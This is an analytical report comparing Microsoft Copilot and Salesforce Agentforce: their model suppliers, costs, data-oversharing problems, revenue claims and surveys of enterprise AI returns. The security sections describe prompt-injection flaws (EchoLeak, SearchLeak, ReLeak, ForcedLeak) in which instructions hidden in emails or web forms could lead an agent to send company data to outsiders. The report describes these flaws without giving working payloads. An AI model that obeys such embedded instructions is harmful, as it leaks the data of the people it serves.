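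Parekh reports that Microsoft is on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year to use Claude in Copilot. Spread over 30 million paid seats, that is about $67 a seat, or nearly a fifth of the $360 list price. The actual share could be higher, because large customers negotiate discounts, or lower, because Microsoft charges separately for some agent features. The cost explains why Lamanna turned back to OpenAI for much of Copilot's agent work once its models had caught up with Anthropic's.

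### Microsoft's MAI models

The MAI models Microsoft released in June 2026 included its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says that Microsoft trained it without distillation, which means teaching a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. If that is true, MAI-Thinking-1 isn't a repackaged version of anyone else's model.

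MAI-Thinking-1 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a difficult programming test. Professional raters preferred it to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison of 1,276 tasks. Microsoft, which calls the model medium-sized, chose both comparisons. By September Microsoft was offering the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in Copilot, so it evidently still wanted Anthropic's models for some work.

The Excel model is the most direct answer to Benioff. Microsoft further trained MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small programming model, in a simulated Excel. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, is scored on each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. According to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*, user feedback shows that the resulting model is as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks". It also costs less to run and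 works on older chips.

That comparison leaves out less common tasks, which may be the ones where users most need help. But a company that trains a model specifically to use spreadsheets is doing much more than adding another company's AI to Excel.

MAI models still handled very little of Copilot's work in July 2026. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, citing Bloomberg, reported that they handled tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook. Copilot had just passed 30 million paid seats, so if the average licence holder made only one request a week, even 100,000 requests would be about one in 300. At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft announced more MAI models for coding, cybersecurity, images, voice and transcription. The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026) said Microsoft's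 pitch centred on the cost of each task.

### Which models Copilot uses now

Outside models still do most of Copilot's work, but they no longer all come from one company. The table draws on Microsoft's current documentation, Parekh, Stan and Microsoft AI.

| Task | Models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Multi-step work in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | OpenAI's and Anthropic's |
| Common Excel tasks | Microsoft's for some requests |
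| Long reports in Researcher | One model writes the report and another improves it; Claude can check OpenAI's work |
| Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across several programs | Anthropic's |
| Images in PowerPoint | Microsoft's, which it began introducing in 2026 |

In September 2026, Microsoft added Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol across the Office programs, along with automatic routing. *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026) explains that users can pick a model or let Copilot choose. Microsoft built the router around its own language model, and it looks for the cheapest model that can do the job well. Parekh reports that most Office users now let the router choose.

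The savings can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that a powerful model costs 10 cents a request and a small one costs 1 cent. Sending 100 requests to the powerful model costs $10. If the router sends 70 easy requests to the small model and the other 30 to the powerful one, the total is $3.70. Such savings explain why Microsoft wants its own small models even if they never become the best available. But if the router misclassifies a hard request as easy, Microsoft saves 9 cents and the customer gets a worse answer.

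In one respect, Microsoft has become more dependent on OpenAI. In July 2026 it began letting Copilot send some requests to models run on OpenAI's own systems, as well as to the versions in Azure. The reason was quicker access to new models, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026). OpenAI both makes and runs the model for those requests, so "repackaged OpenAI" describes that part of Copilot better than it did in January 2025.

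### The same test applied to Salesforce

Salesforce also buys its most advanced AI. When Benioff promoted the Claude-based Slackbot as an alternative to Copilot in February 2026, Microsoft had already switched on Claude in Copilot for most of its customers.

Claudeforce, which Salesforce and Anthropic announced on 26 August 2026, broadened this dependence. Claude is now the default model for Slack and Agentforce Coworker, and one of the models behind the Atlas Reasoning Engine, which determines what an Agentforce agent should do. Salesforce gets Claude through Amazon's cloud, whereas Microsoft runs many of OpenAI's models on its own cloud.

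Salesforce builds the software that connects a model to a customer's business. As in Copilotforce, that software supplies the records, checks the user's permissions and applies the company's rules, while the outside model interprets the request.

The division is similar in ChatGPTforce, announced on 2 December. OpenAI provides ChatGPT, its voice feature and "dots", which are personal agents that keep working between conversations. Salesforce provides the customer data, workflows and approvals. For example, if a customer makes a serious complaint before a sales meeting, a dot might update the salesperson's briefing.

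Benioff defended this arrangement when he launched Claudeforce. "Probabilistic intelligence alone doesn't run a company, and deterministic systems don't reason," he said. He meant that a company needs both language models, which can handle unfamiliar requests but may answer differently each time, and ordinary software, which applies the same rules every time but can't interpret ambiguous requests. This is a good argument, and it applies equally well to Copilot, since Microsoft also combines a bought model with its own data, permissions and checks.

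Some Salesforce employees have worried about relying on a supplier that also competes with them. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an AI assistant that works alongside people in Slack channels, and Salesforce promoted it on social media. Claude Tag competes with Salesforce's Slackbot and Agentforce, and the promotion confused some staff, according to *Salesforce employees are confused about why the company is promoting a competitor* (Constantin, 2026), which cites The Information. It is unclear how many felt this way. Two months later, Salesforce included Claude Tag in the Claudeforce partnership.

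### Whether dependence on outside models matters

Buying a model doesn't make a product poor. A buyer can switch to a better model when one appears, while a company that insists on using its own may be stuck with a weaker one. Microsoft, for example, brought another company's models into Copilot to fix the weaknesses that customers had complained about in Excel and PowerPoint.

Relying on one supplier seems to have hurt Copilot's quality. If Anthropic's models were better at spreadsheets in the summer of 2025, customers got worse results because Microsoft had tied Copilot to OpenAI. Benioff could reasonably have criticised Microsoft for that. But the remedy was to buy from more companies, which is nearly the opposite of what his complaint implied.

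Using more suppliers also has drawbacks. Directions on Microsoft (2026) expected Anthropic's models to raise Microsoft's expenses, and thought Microsoft might respond by charging customers partly by use, which would make their bills harder to predict. Requests to Claude also went to Anthropic's servers in Amazon's or Google's data centres, outside Azure, which some companies may not accept.

The remaining issue is Microsoft's bargaining power with its model suppliers. Nadella told investors in July 2026 that "every model is substitutable" in Microsoft's system, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. That is partly true. If Anthropic raised its prices, Microsoft could move much of the work to OpenAI's models, which it has the right to use until 2032, or move simpler tasks to its own. But Copilot Cowork runs on Anthropic's models, and replacing them could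 be slow or make the product worse.

The terms Salesforce has announced with Anthropic and OpenAI include no comparable licence. Salesforce's leverage comes from the customer records and business rules that both companies' assistants need to be useful to salespeople. It can also make the two compete for its business. But Anthropic and OpenAI are also selling their own assistants to Salesforce's and Microsoft's customers, and if employees come to prefer those, Slackbot and Copilot could become harder to sell.

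## Whether Copilot exposes company data

Copilot has shown employees files that their employers never meant them to see, so Benioff's claim about data exposure had some basis. But he exaggerated when he wrote in October 2024 that "Gartner says it's spilling data everywhere". He seems to have relied on Gartner findings about delayed deployments and extra security work, and those findings don't show data escaping to outsiders. Researchers have since found flaws that could have let outsiders steal data through Copilot, though there are no known thefts.

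### What Gartner found

Benioff had used a version of the line at Dreamforce in September 2024. CRN's *Salesforce Dreamforce 2024* quotes him saying he had read a Gartner report "last week" about "nasty copilots" that were "spilling data all over our customers' floors". He was probably referring to *Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Goss, Cain and Roth, 2024), dated 8 August. It found that only 6 per cent of the IT leaders Gartner surveyed had finished a pilot and were moving to large-scale use, a figure Benioff cited in October.

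Goss and colleagues found that oversharing and security concerns "significantly" affected deployments. That December, Finnegan reported in Computerworld that 40 per cent of the 132 IT leaders had delayed Copilot by three months or more because of oversharing, and that 64 per cent said managing information and security risks had taken significant time and resources.

These figures support Benioff's claim that "customers are left cleaning up the mess" better than his claim that Copilot spills data, because a company that postpones Copilot to correct its file permissions has found the problem before Copilot could expose those files to its staff.

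Many of these problems also predated Copilot. In Gartner's 2023 survey, almost 60 per cent of respondents named oversharing, data loss and content sprawl among the biggest risks in Microsoft 365. Copilot went on sale only that November, so few of them can have been describing its effects. In *A General Counsel’s Guide to Information Governance for Microsoft’s Copilot*, Wicks, Friedmann and Goss (2024) warned companies' lawyers that Copilot would increase these risks unless they dealt with them first.

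Benioff left out Gartner's findings in Copilot's favour. In the August report, 90 per cent of respondents said employees would fight to keep it, although 72 per cent said they struggled to fit it into their daily routines. *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Cain, Goss and Roth, 2024), published ten days before Benioff's post, concluded that employees found value in Copilot but that security work took more effort than companies had expected.

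### Oversharing

Suppose that in 2021 an HR manager at a company with 5,000 staff saves a pay review spreadsheet in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing files. She wants three directors to read it. To avoid adding them one by one, she chooses the setting that lets everyone in the company open the file, and emails the directors a link. All 5,000 staff can now open the spreadsheet, though only she and the directors know where it is.

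Three years later the company buys Copilot. A designer asks it what a fair salary would be for a senior designer. Copilot searches the files she has permission to open, finds the spreadsheet and answers with her colleagues' names and pay.

The HR manager made the mistake long before Copilot arrived, and Copilot applied the permissions as she had set them. But nobody had come across the file in three years. The designer could have found it with SharePoint's ordinary search only if she had thought to look for it, whereas Copilot showed it to her when she asked a reasonable question about her own career. The law firm Troutman (2025) calls the old arrangement, in which exposed files simply went unnoticed, "security by obscurity".

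Copilot also gives employees many more chances to find a file by accident. If 1,000 employees each asked it five questions a day, and one question in 100,000 matched the pay file, someone would find it after about 20 working days on average. These numbers are invented, but a large company may have thousands of such files.

Copilot exposed internal data to employees at some companies in 2024. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024) reproduces part of a Business Insider report, which Benioff publicised. IT departments at some companies had chosen "allow all" for HR software because picking individual users was more trouble. "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails," a Microsoft employee said. Windows Central quotes another as saying that Copilot was very good at sharing things customers didn't realise they had made available, "such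 as salary info".

Microsoft attributes oversharing mostly to how customers configure their systems. That is true of the pay file, but it doesn't fully excuse Microsoft, which sold a powerful search tool to companies whose permissions were often badly managed. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Tony Redmond, an independent Microsoft 365 expert, called the lack of guardrails at launch "staggering".

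Microsoft released new tools and guidance in November 2024. Microsoft (2025) published a version of its plan for dealing with oversharing on 6 January 2025, four days before Benioff's podcast appearance. In the plan's three stages, a company tests Copilot with a small group, fixes risky permissions as it gives out more licences, and then keeps checking. The main tools are SharePoint Advanced Management and Purview, Microsoft's data protection software.

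In a 2026 guide, Microsoft advises customers to identify high-risk sites, temporarily restrict Copilot's use of them, and then correct the permissions. In the example, an administrator could immediately stop Copilot from using the HR site and later limit the pay spreadsheet to the four people who need it. If she took only the first step, Copilot would no longer bring up the spreadsheet, but all 5,000 employees could still open it.

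Jason Wong, a Gartner analyst, called Microsoft's new controls "long-overdue", according to Finnegan. The controls can also be expensive. More than a quarter of the IT leaders in Gartner's 2024 survey had upgraded their licences to get some of Purview's services, so Microsoft earns money from helping customers use Copilot safely. Another Gartner analyst, Dan Wilson, said the work of reducing risks was "significantly greater" than most organisations had planned for (Moore, 2025, *Gartner*).

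### The confidential email error

A company can label an email confidential and set a rule that stops Copilot from using it. In January 2026, Microsoft learned that Copilot Chat was summarising some of these emails anyway, in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages often include the earlier emails in a conversation, so Copilot Chat may have processed what other people had written too.

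Microsoft began releasing a fix for the error in stages on 10 February, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*. Microsoft told ITPro that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". A notice about the error appeared on an IT support site for NHS staff in England. According to TahawulTech, the NHS told the BBC that the emails had stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had been exposed.

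If a lawyer had written a confidential email about a takeover, Copilot Chat could have summarised it for her but not for a colleague without access to it, so the harm was probably small. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) says the error "led to privacy breaches", which goes further than Microsoft's account.

Still, this was Microsoft's fault, unlike the pay file, because customers had set the right rule and Copilot Chat failed to apply it for at least 20 days. Benioff wrote in 2024 that Microsoft lacked proper "enterprise security models". This error supports that complaint better than oversharing does, though it came more than a year later.

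### Flaws that outsiders could have exploited

Researchers have announced three sets of security flaws in Copilot since June 2025. The table draws mainly on Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

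| Name | Found by | Made public | What an attacker could have taken | Did the victim have to click? | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Aim Security | 11 June 2025 | Emails, spreadsheets and chats | No | Before the announcement, about five months after Aim found it |
| SearchLeak | Varonis | June 2026 | Emails, calendar entries and files | Yes, once | By mid-June 2026 |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | Cato AI Labs | December 2026 | Emails, chats and files | No | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

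Microsoft rated both EchoLeak and SearchLeak critical. These flaws are much closer to what most people would call "spilling data", because the data could have left the company. Good permissions would have reduced the damage, since Copilot can only reach what its user can open, but they wouldn't have prevented it.

No one is known to have used the flaws to steal data. Microsoft told Fortune that EchoLeak had affected no customers, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* found no reports of attacks using SearchLeak, and Cato knows of none using ReLeak. The "hackers" in the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, were Cato's researchers. However, a company might not notice such a theft, because Copilot normally reads emails and files.

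Aim discovered EchoLeak in January 2025, so Benioff could not have had it in mind when he wrote his post in October 2024. EchoLeak therefore doesn't support what he said about Gartner, although Copilot may already have had the flaw at the time.

Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, blamed a basic weakness in the design of AI agents. Agents process their user's instructions together with outside material, such as an incoming email, and can't reliably tell which to obey. He thought other companies' agents, including Agentforce, might have the same problem. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to sound alarmed. But the discovery of two more sets of flaws within 18 months suggests he was right that the problem is hard to fix.

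Microsoft is testing a setting that stops Copilot from using emails from outside the user's company. It planned a public preview for June 2026 and general release for June 2027, according to its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026). The setting should make attacks by email harder, but Copilot couldn't then use a customer's emailed complaint to help a manager answer it.

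### The House of Representatives' ban

The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot in March 2024, seven months before Benioff's post. Its chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, told congressional offices that the House would remove and block Copilot on all its Windows devices. The House's Office of Cybersecurity cited the threat of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

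The ban was a precaution, and Szpindor's guidance did not cite an actual leak. The House was worried about where Copilot would send its data, while Gartner was mainly worried about what employees could see inside their own company. The House was not singling out Microsoft, since it had restricted ChatGPT the previous June. The ban covered the commercial version of Copilot, and within days Szpindor announced a review of a more secure government version, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024).

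The House reversed its position on 17 September 2025. It made as many as 6,000 licences available for a year, with "heightened legal and data protections", according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). The House went ahead even though EchoLeak, a widely reported flaw, had become public in June, the same month its technical staff started testing Copilot. This suggests it considered the remaining risk acceptable, at least for a pilot.

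### Whether data concerns still delay Copilot

Data concerns were still delaying some Copilot deployments in 2026, though the best figures come from companies that sell remedies. In July, CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* reported that 66 per cent of organisations had delayed or cancelled deployments for fear of exposing confidential SharePoint data. CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 279 Microsoft 365 decision-makers, according to *Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks* (Mitchell, 2026). The result doesn't show that the problem has grown since Gartner's survey, because Gartner included only delays of at least three months in its 40 per cent.

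ShareGate, which also sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, found that 93 per cent of the organisations it surveyed had fully or partly deployed Copilot. If both surveys described the same companies, at least 59 per cent would have delayed or cancelled a deployment and still have Copilot in at least part of the organisation. The samples differ, so this is only a rough guide, but data concerns seem to delay Copilot deployments more often than they prevent them. Microsoft also doubled its paid Copilot seats between January and July 2026.

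Nearly a third of the organisations using AI in Microsoft 365 told ShareGate that it had led to a data exposure incident, according to HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*. Some of these incidents involved HR records. Yet 93 per cent of IT leaders said their rules for managing Microsoft 365 data were ready for AI. An "incident" could be anything from one employee seeing a colleague's salary to a serious leak, so the figure is weak evidence of how much harm was done. Even if the survey overstates the problem, many IT leaders are probably too confident that they have fixed their permissions.

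## Whether Salesforce's own AI has done better

Salesforce sold Agentforce quickly in its first months, but thousands of customers probably weren't relying on it when Benioff said they were in January 2025. Agentforce has since become a substantial business, but it has had some of the same problems as Copilot, including mistakes and customers whose data wasn't ready for it.

### The "thousands of customers" in January 2025

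Benioff said on the podcast that Salesforce was "in production with thousands of customers". Software is in production when a company uses it for real work and is no longer just testing it. Customers sign deals earlier than that, and many of the first Agentforce deals were free. An airline might sign up in November, start paying in January and let the agent answer passengers in June, so Salesforce could count a paid deal five months before the agent was in production.

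The table shows the deals Salesforce announced, as reported by Fortune (2024), Martin (2024), in *Salesforce Closes 1,000 Agentforce Deals, Marc Benioff Reveals*, Constellation Research's *Salesforce Q2 solid, outlook light with expansion into ITSM on deck*, and Salesforce's results for February and December 2025.

| Announced | All deals since launch | Paid deals |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2024 | 200 | 200 |
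| 17 December 2024 | Not given | Over 1,000 |
| 26 February 2025 | 5,000 | Over 3,000 |
| Results for the quarter to July 2025 | Over 12,500 | Nearly half |
| 3 December 2025 | Not given here | Over 9,500 |

If paid deals rose steadily from 1,000 in mid-December to 3,000 at the end of January, Salesforce had about 2,000 when Benioff spoke on 10 January, so "thousands" was just about true of paid deals. But one company can sign several deals, so there may have been fewer customers than deals. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) wrongly reported the 3,000 paid deals as "3,000 paying clients".

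The claim about production is much harder to believe. In August 2026, Millward reported that Salesforce had put 2,000 more paying customers into production in a quarter, 70 per cent more than in the quarter before. That implies about 1,200 in the earlier quarter. Salesforce is unlikely to have managed thousands in the eleven weeks after Agentforce's release, when it had far fewer buyers. Benioff may have been counting unpaid users or Salesforce's older AI features. *Salesforce Has Already Won Thousands of Agentforce Deals, Claims CEO* (Fisher, 2025) reports that he spoke only of "thousands of Agentforce deals" for the quarter at Davos later in January 2025.

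His claim that Microsoft was "not at that level" is doubtful too. Microsoft said in late October 2024 that nearly 70 per cent of the Fortune 500 used Copilot, up from nearly 60 per cent in its older data. At the end of January, Nadella told investors that more than 160,000 organisations had used Copilot Studio to build agents. Neither figure shows how much these organisations used the tools. Salesforce may still have been ahead in agents that deal with a company's customers without human help, but neither company published a count of those.

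### Sales and use in 2026

Salesforce measures Agentforce's sales as annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the contracts in force on a given day. If a customer starts a $120,000-a-year contract a week before the quarter ends, ARR at the end of the quarter includes the full $120,000, though Salesforce has earned only about $2,300 of it by then.

Agentforce's annual recurring revenue was $540 million in Salesforce's December 2025 results, according to the earnings page on Alpha Spread, a financial data site. It had reached about $1.2 billion by April 2026, and Salesforce (2026) announced in August that it was over $1.5 billion by July. The last increase comes partly from a change of definition, because the July total was the first to include Slackbot and Headless 360, a set of tools that lets outside agents reach Salesforce's data. Salesforce didn't say how much those two added.

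Even with them included, $1.5 billion was only about 3 per cent of Salesforce's annualised revenue that quarter. Benioff preferred a larger number, nearly $4 billion for "AI and data products", but about 60 per cent of that came from Data 360, which combines a company's data for people and software to use.

On 2 December 2026 Salesforce published its results for the quarter to October without giving Agentforce's annual recurring revenue. The figure had still been rising, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*. He also gives an innocent explanation: Salesforce increasingly includes agents in its ordinary licences, so their revenue is harder to separate. The news site Semafor, which first noticed the omission, observed that companies tend to drop a number once it stops helping them. Microsoft had left out its Copilot seat count about five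 weeks earlier, so neither company has given the most useful figure for this comparison for the latest quarter.

Investors can't work out Agentforce's revenue from the rest of the accounts either. For its 2027 fiscal year, Salesforce (2026) regrouped its revenue into "Agentforce Apps" and "Data 360, Platform & Other". "Agentforce Apps" covers whole applications with agents built into them, though a quick reader might take it to mean Agentforce alone.

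Salesforce did publish a count of "Agentic Work Units", meaning tasks completed by its AI. It reported 7.2 billion for the quarter, up from 4 billion in the one before. In August, however, it had put that earlier quarter at 3.2 billion. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) describes the 4 billion as a restated figure, so the recalculation alone raised that quarter's count by 25 per cent. Growth of 80 per cent on the new basis is still fast. But handling a refund might count as one task or as five (find the order, check the policy, send the money, update the record, email the customer), and the total includes work nobody found useful.

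The best evidence for Agentforce is that customers buy more after using it. Miguel Milano, Salesforce's president, said in August that half of bookings came from customers who wanted more credits, which their agents use up as they work. A company that uses up its credits and buys more has probably benefited from the first ones. Faisal also reports that Slackbot has passed 2 million monthly active users.

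The companies that install Salesforce's software were less enthusiastic that month. In a survey by the investment bank TD Cowen, only a third of them reported strong interest in Agentforce, while 56 per cent expected interest to come later and 11 per cent saw little for now, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*. TD Cowen called adoption "subdued". These partners earn money from installations and may have been judging by their own orders. But they see many customers at once and have no reason to disparage a product they sell.

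TechRadar also cites an earlier study by KeyBanc Capital Markets, whose analysts found that customers' data wasn't good enough for them to get the full benefit of agents. Benioff had called Salesforce's data an "unfair advantage", but the records in a CRM evidently aren't always complete or correct.

Two deals Salesforce made in 2026 also fit poorly with the idea that Agentforce was far ahead of its competitors. Salesforce bought Fin, a customer service startup, for $3.6 billion and agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which automates customer service, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026). Companies buy rivals for many reasons, but both of these specialize in customer service, the work Agentforce is best known for.

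The other decision concerned branding, which Benioff had called a "huge disaster" for Microsoft. In October 2025 Salesforce put "Agentforce" into the names of about two dozen products, and Benioff suggested that the whole company might take the name. Less than a year later Salesforce began removing it from product names. Dina (2026) confirmed the change from the company's website in *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names*. Agentforce Sales, for example, became Sales Cloud again.

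### Agentforce revenue and Copilot seats

At list price, Copilot's 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, about seven times Agentforce's $1.5 billion. Large customers get discounts, but even at half price Copilot would bring in more than three times as much as Agentforce.

That comparison shows which company has sold more, not whose customers are happier, and Microsoft had over 450 million office subscribers to sell to. Use also affects the two measures differently. A retailer that buys Copilot for 50 office staff has 50 seats whether the staff open it every hour or never. If the same retailer pays $1 for each customer conversation Agentforce handles, a busy December could double its bill without adding a user. Salesforce also charges by the user, by the agent and by results, so its total mixes several kinds of purchase, and some customers will have paid in advance for credits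 they never spend.

A fair comparison of the two companies' AI products would require knowing how many customers renew each one and how often each does its job correctly. Neither company publishes these figures.

### How reliable Salesforce's agents have been

Salesforce's own researchers produced some of the most discouraging evidence on the second question. In May 2025 Kung-Hsiang Huang and colleagues released CRMArena-Pro, a test of how well AI agents do the work of a CRM user. It gives agents 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and price quotation at simulated companies with invented records. An agent might have to find the right salesperson for an enquiry or decide whether a quote broke company policy.

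The best agents succeeded about 58 per cent of the time in the single-turn version, where one request contained everything they needed. Success fell to about 35 per cent in the multi-turn version, where a simulated user gave only part of the information at first and the agent had to ask for the rest, as it would with most real customers. Agents did best at carrying out set procedures, where the best succeeded more than 83 per cent of the time. They almost never recognised without being told that they should withhold confidential information. Telling them to be careful helped, but often made them worse at the task.

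Huang and colleagues tested language models from several companies working as agents, not Agentforce as customers buy it, with its added rules and checks. The models are about eighteen months old and much better ones have replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to Agentforce now, though a good one to the technology Benioff was selling in early 2025. The month after the paper appeared, he put Salesforce's accuracy at about 93 per cent. The paper's scores and his figure could both be right if his came from easier work, but a buyer who heard only his would have expected too much.

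The Information reported in December 2025 that Salesforce executives trusted large language models less than they had a year earlier, and that the company was putting more fixed rules into Agentforce. For example, the home security company Vivint had instructed its agent to send customers a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but the agent sometimes failed to do so for no clear reason. Salesforce added an ordinary automatic trigger to send the survey. This is sensible engineering, since sending a survey every time doesn't require a model. It also means that part of what customers now get from an "agent" is the kind of software Salesforce was selling before.

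Agentforce has had a security flaw much like Copilot's. In September 2025 the security firm Noma announced ForcedLeak, which could have let an outsider steal customer records. The attacker hid instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the enquiry, the agent could follow those instructions and send data out. Salesforce had restricted the addresses to which agents could send information before Noma's announcement. Adir Gruss, whose firm found the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot, had correctly warned three months earlier that Agentforce might share its basic weakness. Benioff's complaint that Copilot "spills corporate data" was never a good reason to choose Agentforce.

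### Agentforce in Salesforce's own support

Salesforce's strongest evidence comes from its own help site. By February 2025, Agentforce had handled 380,000 conversations there and resolved 84 per cent of them, by the company's count, leaving about 61,000 unresolved. The resolution rate depends on how Salesforce counts people who give up and leave, and on how many of the questions were simple, so the figure is more useful for showing that Agentforce was handling real customer questions than for comparing it with anything else.

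Benioff drew large conclusions from it. On the earnings call that month, he said AI would let Salesforce shift 9,000 support employees more toward sales and marketing, according to CRN. In late August he returned to Logan Bartlett's podcast and said he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed fewer people. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of support employees into other jobs, which accounts for a small part of the reduction of about 4,000.

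The cut is better evidence than any count of deals, because Salesforce would suffer if its customers couldn't get help. It shows that the company trusted Agentforce with much of its own business. But the help may have been worse than before, and Salesforce had other reasons to want lower costs. Agentforce also can't be compared directly with Copilot, because answering repetitive questions about one company's products is easier to automate than varied office work.

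### Disappointment beyond Microsoft

The record so far suggests a third view, that company AI disappointed many of its buyers in these years, whoever made it. Models made mistakes, company data was disorganised, and staff needed time to change how they worked. On this view, Benioff was describing a real feeling among his customers but was wrong to blame Microsoft for it, and he would have heard similar complaints about Agentforce once enough companies had tried it.

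Several surveys support this, though the most famous is the weakest. In July 2025 Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project reported that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. They had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed about 300 publicly known projects. Critics objected to the small sample and the strict definition of success, which required a measurable effect on profits soon after the pilot.

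The 95 per cent figure is also for AI tools built for particular business tasks, and it counts companies that never tried one. About 20 per cent of organisations had reached a pilot and 5 per cent had got a tool working with lasting results, so roughly a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot did better, and nearly 40 per cent of organisations said they had deployed one.

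Larger surveys have found less dramatic results in the same direction. PwC asked 4,454 chief executives in late 2025 and found that 56 per cent had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, while 12 per cent had seen both. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 per cent of the firms reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. This is probably the best of these studies, because it drew on established panels of firms and its authors were not selling AI or advice about it.

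Researchers at the Wharton business school found a more favourable result in October 2025. About three-quarters of the roughly 800 leaders they surveyed at large American companies reported a positive return. People who help to choose AI tools may judge them kindly, but the findings don't have to conflict. A company with costs of $2 billion could spend $1 million on AI and save $3 million. That is an excellent return on the project, but the net saving is only a tenth of one per cent of the company's costs, too little for a chief executive to notice. Similarly, in trials of Copilot, users save time but employers struggle to find the benefit in their results.

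There is also a good argument that these surveys came too early, because companies have often needed years to reorganise their work around a new technology. The executives questioned by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the following three years, a forecast nobody can test yet. According to TechRadar, Gartner made a gloomier forecast in 2025, predicting that companies would cancel more than two in five AI projects by the end of 2027.

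General disappointment with AI doesn't fully excuse Microsoft, because it doesn't explain why many people with access to both ChatGPT and Copilot preferred ChatGPT, or why customers complained of bugs in Excel. But it explains Copilot's modest results better than Benioff's account does, because companies with no connection to Microsoft were also getting modest results.

### Investors' fear for subscription software

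Investors, meanwhile, worried that effective AI agents would reduce Salesforce's income, because it charges for most of its software by the user. If agents let a customer do the work of 100 salespeople with 60, the customer needs 40 fewer licences, and Salesforce loses 40 per cent of that customer's licence income unless it can charge for the agents instead. People in the industry call the feared result the "SaaSpocalypse". This threat is more immediate than the one Nadella described, because the customer can keep its CRM and still pay much less for it.

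Benioff told analysts in August 2026 that it was time for "this nonsense" to stop. His evidence was that few customers were leaving and that the value of new orders was growing at its fastest rate in four years. He expects customers to end up thinking about AI models as rarely as they think about routers and chips, and to keep paying for the applications built on them. In December he called employee seats "durable" and said that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts.

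Low customer turnover is evidence that companies still want the software. Longer contracts are more ambiguous, because a customer that has signed for three years can't cut its seats until the contract ends, even if it already has fewer employees to use them.

The latest results didn't settle the matter. Revenue in the quarter to October rose 13 per cent to $11.6 billion, but $470 million of it came from Informatica, a data company Salesforce had bought, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue grew 8 to 9 per cent, about the same as a year earlier, and some of that growth came from smaller acquisitions. AI has not yet made Salesforce as a whole grow noticeably faster. Its forecast for the next quarter fell short of analysts' expectations, and the shares dropped more than 10 per cent after hours.
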